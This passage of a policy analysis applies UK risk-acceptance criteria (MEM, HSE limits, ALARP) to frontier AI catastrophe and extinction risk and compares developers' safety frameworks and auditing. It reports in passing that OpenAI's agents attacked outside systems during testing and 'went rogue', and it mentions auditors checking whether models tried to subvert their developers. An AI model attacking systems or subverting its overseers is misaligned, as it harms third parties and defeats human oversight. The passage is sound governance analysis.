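MEM's fixed limit and ALARP's weighing of cost against risk do not need an earlier system as a reference, so developers could in principle apply them even to catastrophes that have never happened.

### MEM for eight billion people

The original MEM limit allows one technical system to add 10⁻⁵ to each person's yearly risk. A robotaxi fleet endangers people in one city, but a frontier model could contribute to harm almost anywhere, so the calculation has to include everyone:

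10⁻⁵ × 8,000,000,000 people = 80,000 deaths a year

This is about 52 times the number of people who died on British roads in 2025. The limit would also allow a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the model kills everyone at once, because each person's yearly risk would be the same 10⁻⁵. If twenty systems each used their full allowance this way, the chance of human extinction would be about 2% per century. MEM does lower its limit for accidents that kill many people, but rail engineers designed that reduction with train crashes in mind.

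One way to adapt MEM is to replace the death rate of children with the natural extinction rate of humanity. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall put an upper bound on that rate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be:

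e^(−200,000 / 14,000) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

The true natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower. One twentieth of the bound, the share MEM uses, is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This is close to the ordinary MEM limit only by coincidence, since the ordinary limit comes from child mortality in the 1980s and this one from the age of our species. The adapted limit also has a flaw that the original does not, because it would let a developer create more risk when scientists know less about natural extinction. Mortality tables count actual deaths, whereas 1 in 14,000 is only an upper bound on an unknown rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it likely that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, which would lower the limit to about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

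### A societal limit for the same event

HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years for accidents that kill 50 or more people covers even an accident that kills everyone on Earth, so a literal reading would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 5,000, twenty times the MEM figure. To get a stricter limit for larger accidents, one can lower the permitted frequency in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, N:

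permitted frequency = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)

For eight billion deaths, this gives about 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year. The three extensions compare as follows:

| Starting point | Permitted yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| A twentieth of the extinction bound | 1 in 280,000 | 29,000 |
| HSE's criterion, in inverse proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

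For an accident that could kill everyone in the world, the MEM and HSE figures differ by a factor of eight million. For an explosion that could kill everyone in a village of 1,000 people, they agree, and both would allow it once in 100,000 years. The figures diverge for larger populations because the number of deaths that MEM permits grows with the population, while the extended HSE criterion fixes the expected number at 0.01 a year, so each person's permitted risk shrinks as the population grows.

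None of the three starting points was meant for this use. HSE meant its figure for major industrial sites, and extending it to the whole world multiplies the number of deaths by 160 million. MEM compares an added risk with the normal death rate of a population that survives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the natural risk of extinction, not how much risk a company should be allowed to add. All three calculations also treat extinction as eight billion separate deaths and give no weight to the people who would otherwise have lived later.

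### Numbers for severity, but not for probability

AI policy already includes numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to count as material.

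xAI's safety framework has the same gap. It concerns requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 0% on a criterion that asks for tolerated risk as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. HSE's criterion contains both numbers, so an engineer can check an estimate against it.

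In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe two ways a company could use such a limit. It could estimate a model's risk and compare the estimate with the limit. It could also work out which capabilities, with which safeguards, would keep the risk below the limit, and then test for those capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the second method while estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. They think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set the limit.

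The same year, researchers at Anthropic sketched what a safety case for a very capable model might contain. They wrote that it should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the model. They thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and expected that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

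A record without accidents is no help here. By the rule of 3, it would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 10⁻⁵, so a developer would have to build its estimate from assumptions about how a catastrophe could happen. Suppose it considers one path, a biological attack that kills a million people:

- 100 groups in the world would like to carry out such an attack.
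- Each has a 1% chance per year of seriously attempting it with the model's help.
- The model's safeguards fail in 10% of these attempts.
- When they fail, the attack succeeds in 1% of cases.

The yearly chance of an attack is then:

100 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 12. Testers can attack the safeguards to measure how often they fail, and can partly measure how much the model helps by giving people laboratory tasks with and without it. But the first two figures depend on intentions that people are trying to hide, which testing the model will not reveal. The calculation also leaves out every other path to catastrophe.

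Even the capabilities of a model are hard to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it decided that the model had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In 2024, it dropped a rule that its tests must leave a fixed safety buffer below each threshold, because it could not confidently predict the size of the buffer with its techniques.

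### Why developers use capability thresholds

Developers can at least test a capability before release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them and describes their aim as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". In practice, companies mostly define thresholds by what a model can do, such as how much it would help a novice build a weapon.

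In automated driving terms, a capability threshold resembles a validation target that isn't derived from an acceptance criterion. The manufacturer of an emergency braking system can justify a limit of one unnecessary braking event per 240,000 kilometres because the limit is derived from an accepted rate of collisions. A capability threshold usually specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

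Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much judgement this still requires. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic explains that if models would normally improve ninefold in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the speed would mean they improved 81-fold in that year. In July 2026, it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if automation merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The company says the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

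In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more easily measured limit. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower value is better. For example, a model that on average gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the correct next piece)

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify what milestone would let developers go past the limit or who would verify it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that the first milestone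 should concern how well people can monitor a model.

Such a limit would be absolute, like MEM, and outsiders could check it more easily than a probability of catastrophe. But it would limit the model's ability rather than its danger, and two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if only one had internet access.

### ALARP with an unknown accident rate

ALARP can still be useful when the accident rate is very uncertain. In the biological attack example, suppose the developer could check the identity of users who ask for advanced help with biology, which would cost £5 million a year and reduce the risk by 40%. A better filter for dangerous requests would cost £20 million and halve the risk. The identity checks would remove 8% of the original risk for each million pounds spent and the filter 2.5%, so the checks are better value whether the original risk is 1 in 81,000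 or 1 in 12.

The ranking works because both measures address the same path. To compare the filter with better protection against model theft, the developer would also need to know how much of the risk comes from theft.

Whether the developer has to install the filter depends on the risk, but often only roughly. At the £2.5 million assumed earlier for preventing one death, preventing an attack that kills a million people is worth £2.5 trillion. The filter is worth its cost if:

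yearly chance × 0.5 × £2.5 trillion ≥ £20 million

This holds if the yearly chance is at least 1 in 62,500. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to install the filter if the chance were at least 1 in 625,000. Even the lowest estimate in the example is well above that threshold. A developer can therefore be uncertain about the risk by a factor of several thousand and still know that ALARP requires the filter.

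The method does not work for extinction. Eight billion deaths at £2.5 million each come to £20,000 trillion, roughly 200 times what the world produces in a year. At that value, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would justify spending £20 billion a year to remove it, even before any disproportion factor. But the official value applies to small reductions in individual risk, so nobody can reasonably multiply it by the world's population. The result would also depend almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows.

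ALARP also presupposes an upper limit on risk that a company must not exceed, whatever the cost of staying below it. HSE's limit for the public is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which would allow about a 1% chance of extinction per century if a developer applied it to everyone at once. Without a better limit, a developer could accept any risk as long as every remaining safeguard was too expensive. The most effective safeguard may be not to train the model, but HSE makes an exception for measures that would make the essence of a business impossible, so it might not require this of a company whose business is building the most capable models.

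British inspectors usually rely on established good practice, and developers have had only a few years to establish any. Anthropic used to define "AI Safety Levels" by listing the controls that future models would need. It found these lists too rigid and now uses the levels only for existing safeguards. For future models, it asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This leaves room for better safeguards, but an inspector would have no list to check the company against.

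### Risk tiers in the EU code

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the main catastrophic risks. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities, although the developer may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The developer must also include a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and for safeguards that might fail.

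Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable may not develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk, which it can do by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The Code therefore includes an acceptance decision that can stop a release, as well as a duty to reduce risk. But it lets the developer set the limit, much as ISO 21448 does for car makers, and it accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk.

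Suppose two developers have models that could help a biology graduate produce a known pathogen. One considers the risk acceptable if safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests in tests, and the other requires 99.9%. The first would let through a hundred times as many of these requests, yet both could comply with the Code unless the AI Office challenged the first developer's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the AI Act. California's numerical definition of a catastrophe can help a company decide which harms to assess, but the company still has to set the probability it will accept.

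### Anthropic's acceptance decision

Anthropic separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. For example, at its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. This resembles a limit on the increase in risk, but Anthropic does not quantify "significantly".

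Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations but says it cannot commit to all of them unilaterally. It does promise to publish a risk report every three to six months that analyzes the risk remaining after safeguards. Anthropic says the reports "quantify risk" across all its deployed models, but the policy does not require a numerical probability.

The policy comes closest to a limit when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to delay development and deployment until it has that argument, but the promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the same model could go ahead with the same risk because a competitor had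 caught up.

Otherwise, the policy mostly commits the company to reducing risk and explaining what remains. Anthropic sets ambitious goals for better safeguards but calls them public goals, not hard commitments. It says it can still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. But such a pause is at the company's discretion, and outsiders cannot tell in advance what level of risk would lead to one.

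### OpenAI's safety cases before training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The requirement would apply earlier than most acceptance decisions, which concern release. This matters because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during testing, before any release.

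OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release.

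Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the company would review a safety case:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague from outside that team writes a dissenting report, which looks for weaknesses and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the training run.
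4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company pauses all the runs it affects.

The veto lets the most cautious reviewer decide, which is stricter than a majority vote. However, OpenAI has not published a level of risk at which a reviewer must use the veto. Its proposal is a strong procedure for checking an argument about risk, but it sets neither a numerical limit nor a test, such as gross disproportion, for when the company may stop reducing the risk.

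### When competition decides what is reasonable

The main objection to ALARP for frontier models is that competition can make almost any delay look unreasonable. Suppose a month of extra testing would halve the risk of the biological attack for a year but lose the developer £1 billion in sales to a rival, fifty times the cost of the filter. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would require the delay only if the yearly risk were at least 1 in 12,500. The developer's estimates range from 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 12, so it could avoid the delay by choosing an assumption that puts the risk below that threshold.

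There is some evidence that such pressure affects decisions. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, months before the company's agents went rogue. OpenAI reportedly ignored the warnings to meet release deadlines. But OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Companies can therefore pause despite competitive pressure, but every pause makes the next one harder if competitors carry on.

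Most of the lost £1 billion is arguably not a cost to society, because customers who buy from a rival for a month still get a capable model and their money goes to another company. A regulator could exclude sales lost to competitors and count only the cost of staff and computers and any benefits that customers miss. If that came to £50 million, ALARP with a factor of 10 would require the extra testing at any yearly risk above 1 in 250,000, which covers the whole range of estimates. But excluding lost sales would depart from British case law, in which courts weigh the sacrifice that the company itself has to make.

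External auditors could at least check the developer's assumptions. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to assess claims about, for example, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

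Anthropic has to arrange an external review only when its oversight trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic asks these reviewers to recommend further ways to reduce risk, which is close to what an ALARP inspector does. But it doesn't promise to tell them which safeguards it rejected or what those would have cost. Without that information, reviewers can say that a model is dangerous but will struggle to say whether the company has done everything reasonably practicable.

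A regulator can impose the same delay on every company in its jurisdiction, so that a careful developer does not lose customers to a careless one there. Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements based on capabilities in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that, on the same day, California's governor signed two laws setting up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's argument is good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence. National rules alone would leave a developer exposed to competitors abroad.

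Shared good practice could spread faster than law. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If all three adopted the same filter, none of them could call it unreasonable. But they could also agree on safeguards they already have and leave out expensive ones, in which case all three could fall short of ALARP, as HSE warns a whole industry can. The standards body could reduce this risk by asking each member to publish the safeguards it rejected, with the estimated cost and effect of each.
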